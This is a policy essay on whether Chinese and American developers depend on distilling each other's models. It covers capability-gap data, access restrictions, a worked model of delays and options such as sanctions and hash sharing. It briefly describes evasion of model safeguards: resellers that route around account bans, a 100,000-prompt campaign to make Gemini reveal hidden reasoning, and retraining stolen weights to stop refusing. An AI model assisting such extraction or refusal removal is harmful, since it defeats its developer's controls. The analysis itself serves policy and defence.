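Borrowing between American and Chinese developers runs in both directions. Thinking Machines, an American company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. It pretrained the model from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The company says it then began post-training with supervised fine-tuning on answers from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

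This first step took a small fraction of the compute. Most of the rest went into RL, with more than 30 million attempts, about as many as Lambert had estimated. Inkling's arrangement of experts largely follows DeepSeek-V3. Thinking Machines trained most of the model's weights with Muon, an optimiser (the rule for adjusting weights) that Moonshot had also adapted for Kimi K2. Raschka, who writes about language model design, points to some less common features, such as small filters that mix information from neighbouring tokens. Thinking Machines has not published any tests of how much these help.

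Inkling ended up ahead of Kimi K2.5 in some areas. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that it leads by 54.3% to 50.7% on SWE-Bench Pro and by 63.8% to 51.3% on a newer version of Terminal-Bench, though the company used in-house software to get Inkling's Terminal-Bench score. The two models score almost the same on graduate-level science. Inkling was still far from the frontier, since Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro. The results fit Lambert's view of distilled data as a way to get started, but Thinking Machines didn't report how Inkling would have done without the borrowed answers.

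If some of the replies that Moonshot allegedly collected from Claude before February 2026 went into Kimi K2.5, then Thinking Machines, an American start-up, has trained indirectly on Claude's text through a Chinese model. Anthropic could not have prevented this by blocking Thinking Machines, and Moonshot can't now withdraw weights that anyone can download. Moonshot could keep its next model private, in which case Thinking Machines would need another teacher or a seed of its own.

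Other American companies have built on Chinese models more directly. *One Token Is Enough* mentions Deep Cogito, which trained a model from DeepSeek's V3 base. Epoch AI has also seen suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs, but isn't sure how much weight to give such evidence.

### Where the chips come from

Developers have far fewer alternatives for hardware. Microsoft, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek all trained their models on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has also invested in Thinking Machines, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) mentions the company's reported multibillion-dollar deal for computing from Google, a competitor.

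Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and trains Gemini on them. If Nvidia stopped selling chips, Google could continue training models, and so could companies that rent TPUs from it. But the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the processors for both Nvidia and Google, so a halt there would stop new supplies of both. Huawei's chips are made in Chinese factories, so their production would continue, though export controls and scarce memory keep the numbers small.

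### Counting the routes

The table applies the test to seven developers. All of them use the Transformer and text from the web, so it leaves these out.

| Developer | Made itself | Took from others | What others could still withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4; o1, the first reasoning model | experts' data from Mercor; Nvidia chips | chips |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini; chips of Google's own design | experts' data from Mercor; chip manufacturing | chip manufacturing |
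| Microsoft | base model, reasoning by RL, environments for software tasks | designs from Google, Nvidia and DeepSeek; OpenAI's tokens; Qwen models to select data; Nvidia chips | chips, licensed data |
| Thinking Machines | base model, large-scale RL | answers from Kimi K2.5; design from DeepSeek; Nvidia chips | chips, future open-weight models |
| DeepSeek | V3 base model, GRPO, reasoning by RL in R1-Zero | Nvidia chips; allegedly, outputs of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | chips, American outputs |
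| Moonshot | Kimi base models, its version of Muon, data for agentic work | allegedly, outputs of 18 American models | chips, American outputs |
| Alibaba | Qwen base models, which many others use | allegedly, at least 151 million exchanges with Claude | chips, American outputs |

If Anthropic alone withholds its model, a follower that needs first examples of a skill can still get them from other companies' closed models, open-weight models, paid experts, or its own model's successes in RL. It can lose any one of these sources without losing the others, although open-weight models would probably improve more slowly if their developers lost access to closed models.

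If every rival's model is off limits, including the open ones, two routes remain. A developer can pay people for training data, or it can have its model learn from its own successful attempts, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Most would do both. OpenAI reached the frontier when it had no stronger model to learn from, so at least one of these routes, or some mixture, was enough for a rich company. Microsoft's attempt, the best documented by a follower, ended about a year behind the frontier.

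Also blocking the spread of new methods would leave both routes open but make them slower and more expensive. If sharing a starting point counts as dependence, there has only ever been one route, since every developer in the table started from the same published ideas.

The number of independent routes depends on which chip company developers lose access to. Without Nvidia, they could still use Google's chips, which have already been used to train record-setting models. Losing TSMC would leave Chinese manufacturing as the only large established alternative, and no model trained on Chinese-made chips has reached the frontier. So by the strictest version of the test, there is only one proven route, and TSMC could close it more easily than any model's owner could.

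## How the gap moved as access to the best models narrowed

American companies have been restricting access to their models since 2024, which provides a rough test. If followers depend on distillation, they should have fallen further behind as access narrowed. They mostly didn't, at least until late 2026. But the restrictions didn't fully block access, and the usual measurements of the gap have faults that could hide an effect.

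### What American companies closed off

OpenAI blocked API traffic from China in July 2024. That September it released the first version of o1 and hid the model's reasoning traces, showing users only a summary. Google did the same with Gemini in May 2025. In September 2025 Anthropic, which had never offered Claude in China, also barred companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based.

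In 2026 enforcement became the main concern. Anthropic published its first count of fraudulent accounts in February. After its larger disclosure in September, it added technical barriers to collecting Claude's reasoning in bulk, according to Qi. By late November OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their blocks. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) names the tighter blocks as one cause of delays to Z.AI's GLM-5.5.

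Anthropic also kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release, giving it only to a limited group of users on 7 April 2026. The company released nothing comparable to the public until Claude Fable 5 on 9 June.

Most of these restrictions were easy to get around. Anthropic's counts for the summer of 2026 were far higher than those it published in February, so Chinese developers may have had more of Claude's text that July than ever before. The test depends on access having fallen, which may not have happened before the autumn of 2026.

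### The gap in the meantime

The table lists the main restrictions alongside the gap between the best Chinese and American models. The gaps up to April 2026 come from Epoch AI's scores, and the last comes from SCSP. Each score has a margin of error of a few points, so only the larger changes in the gap mean much.

| Date | Latest restriction | Chinese model | American model | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
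| January 2025 | OpenAI hides o1's traces | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | 3 |
| July 2025 | Google hides Gemini's traces | Qwen3-235B | Grok 4 | 2 |
| November 2025 | Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies | Kimi K2 Thinking | Gemini 3 Pro | 9 |
| January 2026 | none new | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 6 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic limits access to Mythos Preview | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 6 |
| July 2026 | none new | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | 5 |

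DeepSeek nearly caught up with OpenAI in January 2025, after OpenAI had blocked access from China and hidden o1's reasoning traces. DeepSeek either got the traces anyway, as OpenAI alleges, or managed without them, so the restrictions did not hold it back much.

The second half of 2025 fits the prediction better. For six months after July, the best Chinese score hardly moved, while the best American score rose by about seven points. The stall began two months after Google hid its traces. But it ended in January 2026 even though no restriction had been lifted, and over the next six months the best Chinese score rose about as fast as the American one.

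Training compute explains the stall at least as well. Epoch AI estimates that R1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 each took between 4 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the compute used for leading Chinese models hardly grew during 2025. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3's pretraining took five or six times as much. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max doesn't fit this explanation. It scored no better than the others, although it may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, an estimate Epoch AI calls speculative.

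The Chinese lag has averaged seven months since 2023. Epoch AI gives an average of four months for open-weight models since January 2026, but this is weak evidence that the Chinese lag has shrunk, even though most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI also puts the same gap at 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The two measures needn't agree exactly, because the record score rises in jumps.

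### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, 37 days after Claude Fable 5 came out. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third on its own index, with a score of 57. The company's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) notes that only three points separated the top three models.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculates how long before K3 an American model had reached the same score. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis' index and, using a preliminary score, 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI.

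The difference comes from the choice of tests. Agentic work and short coding problems made up 58% of Artificial Analysis' index, and K3 was strong at those. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. On Moonshot's own list of 35 tests, K3 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and higher than Fable 5 on 12, but the list included no tests of cybersecurity or long documents and little mathematics. Changing the index moved K3's lag by three or four months, not much less than the five to eight months that losing distillation might add.

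If Fable 5 came out too late for Moonshot to distil it into K3, as Lambert argues, K3 shows what Moonshot could do with older teacher models. It isn't an example of a model built after access had closed.

The effects of the autumn 2026 crackdown will also take time to appear in finished models, possibly until well into 2027. A developer that lost access to Claude in October or November would still have had the transcripts it had collected, and any model already in training would have benefited from them.

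### Government tests

Followers may also look closer to the leaders than they are because they tune their models to public tests. The best check comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, including two that were not public. It chose the benchmarks without regard to the results.

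CAISI's method resembles the ECI but works with individual tasks. A model with 200 more points has three times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 93% of the time.

That put V4 level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 had matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI's scores (in per cent) suggest that tuning does not explain the whole six-month difference.

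| Test | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | yes | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond | yes | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | no | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | no | 79 | 63 | 46 |

DeepSeek's V4 was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, and 16 behind on PortBench, a private one. But Opus 4.6 was also further behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench (18 points) than on SWE-Bench Verified (2 points). PortBench separates good models better than SWE-Bench Verified does, whoever made them. DeepSeek may still have tuned V4 to the public tests, but V4's deficit would have looked larger on PortBench even if it hadn't.

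CAISI's other evaluations do not show the lag growing. In November 2025 CAISI rated Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, though behind the leading American models. In July 2026 it found GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025 (CAISI, 2026). That is a lag of roughly half a year, slightly less than V4's.

### Why the gap jumped in October

Until early October, most reports of the gap showed it closing. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, which estimated the performance gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record.

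Percentage gaps like these can shrink as tests age, even if the follower doesn't catch up. Suppose a leader always stays one unit of capability ahead of a follower, and a test follows Epoch AI's curve with α = 1. When the leader scores 50%, the follower scores 27%. Once both have gained three units, they score 95% and 88%. The gap in scores has fallen from 23 points to 7, but the follower is still one unit behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also warn against judging models from every period by one set of tests, because each test reflects the period in which it was made.

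Artificial Analysis replaced many of its tests that autumn. In September it dropped GPQA Diamond, which had become too easy, and gave more weight to private tests "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On 27 October it introduced a version of its index that gave 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The gap between the best model and the best open-weight one widened from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had yet to release, scored 46. The best model that anyone could download scored 32.

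Restricted access can't have caused the jump, because the same models were given different tests that day. The old index may have overrated Chinese models. Ageing tests are only part of the explanation, because the leader scored about the same on the new index as it had in July (58 against 60).

K3.1 Pro's results were very uneven. It scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest of any model, on a test Artificial Analysis had kept from the old index. On the new Terminal-Bench-Science, where models also work by typing commands but do scientific research, it scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Moonshot may have tuned the model to the older test, or it may have trained the model heavily on software and little on science. To find out whether the gap had been this wide all along, someone would have to run the models of 2025 on the new tests.

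By early December the gap had grown again, to 18 points (65 against 47). This time both the tests and the Chinese model were nearly the same as before, and nearly all the change came from the American side, where Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 in November. An American release had also widened the gap in November 2025, from about 5 ECI points when Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking to 9 points twelve days later, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

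### The distance to unreleased models

All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. The leaders' best models may be further ahead, and the difference depends on how long each side keeps a finished model to itself:

lag between in-house models = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview, for example, from 24 February 2026, though perhaps not in its final form. The public could not use a Claude model of about that level until Fable 5 came out 15 weeks later. If the public lag is five months, and Anthropic takes three and a half months to release a model while Moonshot takes, say, one month, the in-house lag would be seven and a half months.

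Withholding a company's best model also biases the test. Followers can't distil the model, which could set them back, but the best public score stays lower, so they appear to be catching up. Kimi K2.6 was 6 points behind the best public model in April 2026. The gap would have been 9 points if Mythos Preview were included, based on Scaling01's estimate that it would score 161.

Scaling01 also estimates when Chinese developers will match Mythos Preview. Moonshot and Z.AI would each match it in late December 2026 if they kept up their recent pace, almost nine months after the model's limited release. The slower trend across all Chinese models gives a date of March 2027, a lag of 11 months. Both dates are extrapolated from a handful of models, on the assumption that the autumn's restrictions have no effect.

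### Telling the effect of distillation from that of chips

Those restrictions coincided with tighter chip controls, so the next measurements will be hard to interpret. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag could reach nine months. That would be only a month more than CAISI measured in April, so it would be weak evidence about the effect of either the access restrictions or the chip controls.

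Having fewer chips can lengthen a follower's average lag just by delaying its releases. Suppose a follower releases a model every six months, and each is four months behind the frontier at release. Just before the next release, the follower is ten months behind, so its average lag is seven months. If it releases only once a year, the average rises to ten months, even though each model is still four months behind at release. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing. To see the effect of distillation, one should therefore compare each model with the frontier on the day it comes out.

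Comparing different skills within one model is more informative, because the same developer made the whole model with the same chips. Cybersecurity is a promising case because American companies restrict what their public models will do in this area, so a follower can collect fewer good examples. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI compared Kimi K3's cyber skills with those of American models whose safeguards were switched off. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached, on average, step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never ran arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws.

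K3 was thus much further behind in cybersecurity, which was hard to distil, than in coding, where Claude's transcripts were easier to get. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. This is the pattern one would expect if Moonshot relied on American outputs, and it's better evidence of that than the overall gap. But Moonshot may have worked less on cybersecurity, which was missing from the tests it chose to publish. A stronger test would follow one skill over time to see whether Chinese models stopped improving at it after American companies began to withhold it.

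The clearest evidence would come from comparing developers that distil with similar ones that don't, before and after the autumn of 2026. Both groups lose chips, but only the distillers lose much from a ban on distillation. Suppose the distillers' lag on release day grew from 7 months to 13, and the others' from 9 to 12. The loss of chips and other shared causes would explain three of the distillers' six extra months, and the loss of outputs to distil would explain the other three. If both groups' lags grew by the same amount, distillation would have mattered little.

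ByteDance and Tencent are the obvious candidates for the second group, since neither appears in Anthropic's counts. They aren't ideal, because they may have distilled other companies' models without anyone reporting it, and they can afford more chips than Moonshot can. It would help if Washington relaxed its chip rules while OpenAI and Anthropic kept up their blocks, because any followers that then recovered quickly would have been held back mainly by a lack of chips.

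## What restricting one model's outputs or weights achieves

Nobody can yet measure how much distillation alone affects the gap, but simple arithmetic gives the most that anyone could gain by closing off a particular model. Suppose a leader has just reached some level of capability. Let D₀ be the number of months a follower needs to reach the same level without a rival's model as a teacher, and let Dᵢ be the number it needs with teacher i. The follower takes the quickest route:

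delay = min(D₀, D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ)

Blocking access to the best teacher model delays a follower only by the difference in time between that route and the next quickest. Blocking any other teacher causes no delay, because the follower wasn't relying on it. If every teacher is blocked, the delay is D₀ minus the smallest Dᵢ.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a follower needs 9 months to reach the frontier alone, 6 months if it distils model A, 6.5 if it distils model B and 7 if it distils model C. Two American companies sell access to A and B through their APIs, and anyone can download the weights of C.

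| Closed to the follower | Quickest route left | Delay (months) | Gain (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | A | 6 | – |
| A | B | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| B | A | 6 | 0 |
| A and B | C | 7 | 1 |
| A, B and C | no teacher | 9 | 3 |

Acting alone, A's owner gains two weeks by shutting the follower out completely, and B's owner gains nothing by doing the same. Together they gain a month, twice the sum of their separate gains, so they have a good reason to cooperate. The last row is possible only if C's developer never released the weights.

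The gain from restricting a model's outputs or weights doesn't grow over time. If the restriction makes a follower reach every capability level a month later, the follower stays a month further behind but doesn't lose another month each year.

In practice, a follower also distils from more than one model. It might learn software from model A and mathematics from model B, so losing access to A would set it back in software but hardly affect its mathematics.

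The real counterpart of the 6 months is the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI has measured for Chinese models, whose developers had access to American teacher models for most of that time. Nobody has measured D₀, but rough estimates so far range from a few months in one skill to eight months overall. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says that a direct test, comparing models trained with and without the distilled data, would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that outsiders have neither the base model nor the data.

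### When one model matters more

Closing off one model gains more time if that model is far ahead. If the follower could reach the new level in 3 months by distilling A, and the other numbers stayed the same, closing off A alone would gain 3.5 months. That is more than closing off all three teachers gained before. The leading models have mostly been too close in general capability for this to apply, including in the summer of 2026.

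Restricting A can still delay the follower if only A is good at some new kind of work. Suppose the follower could learn this skill from A in 2 months or develop it alone in 9. If B acquires the skill 3 months from now, the follower can wait and then learn it from B in 2 months, for a total of 5. Blocking access to A therefore delays the follower by 3 months, not the 7 it would lose if it had to develop the skill alone. A's owner mostly gains the time until a second company catches up.

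Imperfect enforcement reduces the gain further. Suppose the 6 months with A include one month for collecting outputs. If A's owner bans enough accounts to cut the rate of collection by a third, collecting takes six weeks and the total rises to 6.5 months. Using B also takes 6.5 months, so banning more of the follower's accounts would not delay it any further.

Or suppose that A's and B's owners each have an 80% chance of shutting the follower out entirely. Both succeed 64% of the time. The follower keeps A in 20% of cases and has to settle for B in another 16%, so its expected delay is

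0.20 × 6 + 0.16 × 6.5 + 0.64 × 7 ≈ 6.7 months

The owners gain about three weeks out of a possible month. If C didn't exist, they would gain two months out of a possible three. With five such companies instead of two, all five would succeed only a third of the time. This assumes that one company's failure doesn't make another's more likely, which is doubtful when the same reseller sells access to several companies' models.

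### Identity checks and hidden reasoning

Much of the blocking so far relies on checking who the customer is. According to CNAS, a developer can look at the content of a request, who sends it, which network it comes from and how the customer behaves over time. Chinese buyers hide their identity and network behind resellers called transfer stations, which route requests through bought or fraudulent accounts and servers abroad, many of them in Hong Kong and Singapore. These resellers advertise on ordinary shopping sites, where the largest seller of access to Claude has made over 50,000 sales. One relay company, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses, so bans raise the price of access through a business like this but don't end it.

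Resellers can't disguise the prompt itself, because the model has to process it, so a developer can still look for prompts that seem designed to produce training data. But when customers use Claude through Amazon's cloud, their requests go to Amazon, which promises not to share their inputs and outputs with the model's developer. Dropping that promise would help to catch distillers, but would remove a privacy protection that businesses rely on.

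Identity checks also don't stop developers from buying other people's conversations with a model, because the customers who had those conversations were genuine. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct campaigns may be simple enough to stop, but that preventing these purchases is much harder.

Stricter checks also burden honest customers. Toner warns that many of the possible methods would flag legitimate activity by mistake. For example, a university team testing a model may send thousands of similar prompts, which looks much like distillation. Students and small developers may also find it harder than large firms to prove who they are.

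In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026), a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, nevertheless holds the companies mainly responsible. He calls their APIs "embarrassingly porous" and says hobbyists on Discord got into Anthropic's most restricted model before its public release. He argues that a company that wants the government to treat its outputs as strategic assets should protect them accordingly.

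Hiding a model's reasoning makes it a less useful teacher, but a follower can still learn from it. Suppose A and B both hide their traces, and learning from either now takes 8 months. The follower switches to C, because C is open-weight and anyone who runs it can read its reasoning. The delay is 7 months, the same as if A and B had blocked the follower altogether.

Hidden reasoning traces also leak. CNAS cites a campaign, detected by Google, that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. Hiding traces deprives researchers of useful material and customers of a way to see where an answer went wrong. Interconnects notes that prominent early research on reasoning built on Gemini's traces before Google hid them.

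### Sharing information between companies

When a follower gets GPT's answers through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, each company sees only part of the campaign. If the companies shared what they saw, they could recognise the whole. Such sharing is the measure most likely to close off both A and B in the example.

Toner told the Senate that American AI companies already share some information under a 2015 cybersecurity law, but that their lawyers seem to advise them to limit this sharing for fear of antitrust liability. CNAS says the Stored Communications Act is another obstacle because it restricts what providers may disclose about their customers. Toner and CNAS both want the Justice Department to clarify what companies may do.

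CNAS suggests a shared database of hashes, short codes computed from suspicious prompts. If two companies find matching codes, they are probably dealing with the same campaign, and they can learn this without showing each other their customers' text. An ordinary hash changes completely when someone alters a single word, so the companies would need a kind that gives similar prompts similar codes.

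Mistakes would spread between companies and could harm lawful users. A researcher whom one company wrongly identifies as a distiller could lose access to every leading model at once. CNAS wants to keep legitimate users' personal details out of the exchange, which would help protect their privacy but wouldn't necessarily prevent them from losing access by mistake.

The effect of restrictions also depends on which developers take part. In June, xAI didn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that CNAS would build on. If distilling Grok worked almost as well as distilling the other models, leaving it out would waste most of the effort spent restricting them.

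The government could also help smaller companies. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes an October proposal to give this job to NIST, the federal standards agency. Voluntary guidance would burden lawful users very little, but it can't be too specific. CNAS warns that publishing detection methods in detail would show distillers how to avoid them.

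### Sanctions and bills in Congress

Sanctions are meant to make distillation too costly for the company that does it. As Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require the government to assess distillation campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in April. It was evidently not yet law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged lawmakers to pass it to allow more time to develop American models safely.

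The government also has existing powers. Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation, according to Axios. The Entity List names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply with controlled goods. IAPS suggests using the list, along with a 2022 law on intellectual property theft, against AI companies that distil without permission.

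Putting Moonshot on the Entity List might not stop it from buying Claude's answers, because the Commerce Department doesn't currently count cloud computing or API access as controlled items, according to CNAS. Congress could change this by passing the Remote Access Security Act, or the president could declare an emergency and forbid Americans to sell AI services to named companies. CNAS proposes first cutting resellers off from the American financial system and banning the sale of AI services to the Chinese developers. If the developers kept distilling, it would then impose full financial sanctions on them too. Just Security also favours sanctions, arguing that AI companies' technical defences will not deter Chinese developers.

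Listing Chinese AI developers would also hurt American businesses. Axios notes that many American companies build on these developers' models, and that a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, cites figures showing that Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026.

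Sun Media (2026), a Taiwanese news outlet, summarises other objections to the Theft Act. The Act's definition of distillation relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. Critics want the Act to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to protect open-source development and safety research explicitly. They also think the public list would require too little evidence and depend too much on what AI companies disclose. Fedasiuk supports sanctions but shares the concern about relying on AI companies' disclosures. He wants CAISI or another independent body to learn to verify distillation campaigns, so that the government doesn't punish a foreign company based only on its competitor's claims.

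### Withholding the model

A company can protect its outputs more reliably by not selling them, or by offering the model only inside its own products. Interconnects raised the second possibility in February but doubted that any leading developer would give up its API soon. In the original example, ending API access to A would delay the follower by two weeks, but A's owner would lose all its API sales and lawful developers would lose the best model. Ending access looks more worthwhile if A is far ahead or has a dangerous skill that no other model has.

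Interconnected doesn't expect delayed or restricted releases to change much, because some Chinese developers have other sources of data. For those developers, D₀ is close to the smallest Dᵢ, so restricting outputs achieves little.

### How strict to be

Fedasiuk wants sanctions against developers that use fake accounts and evasion software to extract a competitor's outputs, but he considers it fair competition to distil a model that its developer has deliberately made open. He concedes that sanctions will "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. Some developers would still get outputs through intermediaries in other countries, though he thinks sanctions would make that slower, costlier and smaller in scale.

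He objects that American companies pay for research while Chinese companies copy the results by fraud and give them away, which undercuts American prices. By that argument, stopping the copying could be worthwhile even if it delayed Moonshot by only two weeks. It would be less worthwhile if Moonshot switched to distilling another model and kept releasing cheap models.

The length of the delay matters to people who want American companies to slow down without being overtaken. Suppose the companies stop at a certain level for eight months to work on safety. In the example, a follower with access to A reaches that level after six months, before the pause ends. With no teachers it would take nine months, and those extra three months would keep the Americans ahead when they resumed. But if the follower can use C, it catches up after seven months, so blocking only A and B would not preserve the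 American lead.

This gives tilmanr and Schaeffer a good reason to single out distillation. Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, shares part of their worry. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Parrack writes that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can quickly catch up by distilling models, stealing weights or copying methods. A slower pace would give American companies time to improve their security.

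But Parrack thinks the United States could risk slowing down mainly because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company might have 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates could make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. If so, a follower that caught up through distillation during the pause would not necessarily stay level afterwards, and it would have no stronger model to distil for the next step. Distillation is therefore a serious threat to a pause if the first few months afterwards are decisive, but less of one if American companies have time to use their extra chips.

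In February, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that fully restricting distillation seemed almost impossible and that restricting chip sales would be "far more impactful". The calculation supports part of this. A follower that loses access to a teacher model can take another route, but having fewer chips slows every route, because the follower needs compute whether or not it trains on a teacher's outputs.

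How much more chip controls would achieve than a crackdown on distillation depends on enforcement. On the earlier rough estimates, losing distillation entirely would set a follower back five to eight months, while a doubling of the leaders' relative compute would set it back about three months. A crackdown on distillation would have to achieve roughly 40–60% of its full effect to match one doubling of the compute gap. That would be hard when a follower can choose among several closed models and download others. It would be easier for a single skill that only one or two companies can teach.

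Chip controls and restrictions on distillation also affect each other. Suppose a chip shortage raised a follower's delay from 9 months to 13 without a teacher, but only from 6 to 8 with A as its teacher. Access to A would then save the follower five months instead of three, giving it more reason to distil. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues more broadly that export controls make Chinese companies depend more on their government for resources, which strengthens their incentives to acquire foreign capabilities. That is a reason to expect more distillation under chip controls, but it doesn't show that the controls fail to slow anyone down. Anthropic and CNAS both want to restrict chips and distillation together.

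### The developers who obey the rules

Sequoia Capital is more worried about American developers of open models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service bar these developers from using GPT and Claude as teacher models, so they use Chinese open-weight models instead, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5.

In the example, a law-abiding American developer can use only C and needs 7 months, whereas a Chinese developer with fake accounts can use A and needs 6. Terms of service therefore delay the developer that obeys them more than the one that doesn't. Better enforcement would remove the Chinese developer's advantage but wouldn't make the American developer any faster.

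Sequoia proposes that the leading companies sell the right to train on their models' outputs. Approved companies in the United States and allied countries could buy it, subject to usage limits and audits. The licensed models might be somewhat behind the frontier, and the most sensitive biological and cyber skills could remain off limits. In *Distillation Under TRUST*, Thakker (2026) proposes a similar route for India, as an alternative to Chinese open-weight models.

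Licensing would make the rules fairer, but it could weaken the block on Chinese developers, because Sequoia would let buyers release the resulting models openly. Suppose an American start-up licenses A's outputs, trains a model on them and publishes the weights. If a follower could use this model to reach the target in 6.5 months, it would get there as quickly as with B, even though A and B had both blocked it. The companies could prevent this by forbidding buyers to release their weights, but then licensing would do little for open models.

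Sequoia has a financial interest in cheaper training for start-ups, but its warning about dependence on Chinese models still has some merit. It cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed limiting foreign access to advanced models. If they did, American developers would lose the stronger teacher models they expected to get next.

### What a copy of the weights adds

A follower that obtains a model's weights has the whole model and doesn't need to train a student model. Toner calls weights the companies' "crown jewels" and says a leading model's file is probably several terabytes, which makes it hard but possible to steal. Copying four terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about nine hours.

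| | Outputs through an API | A copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | part of it, after more training | all of it, once the model is running |
| Probabilities for every token | no | yes |
| Changes to the model | only those the owner allows | any |
| Owner can cut off access | yes | no |
| Who supplies the chips to run it | the owner | whoever has the copy |
| Training data and methods | no | no |
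| The next model | only if the owner sells access | no |

A follower that has the model's weights can see its full output probabilities, which make on-policy distillation possible. It can run the model as often as its chips allow, without an account that anyone could ban. It can also train the model to stop refusing requests or teach it new skills.

Suppose the follower could steal A and get it running in half a month. Its next-best route takes 6 months, so preventing the theft would delay it by 5.5 months, eleven times the delay from blocking A's outputs. But if B's owner has weaker security, the follower can steal B instead and lose very little.

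A copy of A's weights doesn't include the data, experiments and practical know-how behind the model, so a thief couldn't simply repeat the training on a larger scale. When A's owner released a better model, the thief would have to steal again or develop a comparable one itself. The theft would still help in the meantime, because the thief could use A as a teacher for its own models and as a research assistant.

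The thief would also need chips to run the model. Distilling through an API leaves Chinese developers' own chips free for other work, as CNAS notes, but running stolen weights would occupy them. Similarly, Thompson points out that anyone can use Kimi K3 without paying to develop it, but they still have to pay to run it. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, which is less than OpenAI charges for Sol, but Kimi reportedly needs many more tokens to reach an answer, which can cancel out the saving.

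Parrack's estimate of a nine-to-one compute advantage implies that the United States could still run about nine times as much AI if a theft gave both countries equally good models. That advantage would matter less for a task that needs only a few copies of a model, such as finding one serious flaw in a widely used program.

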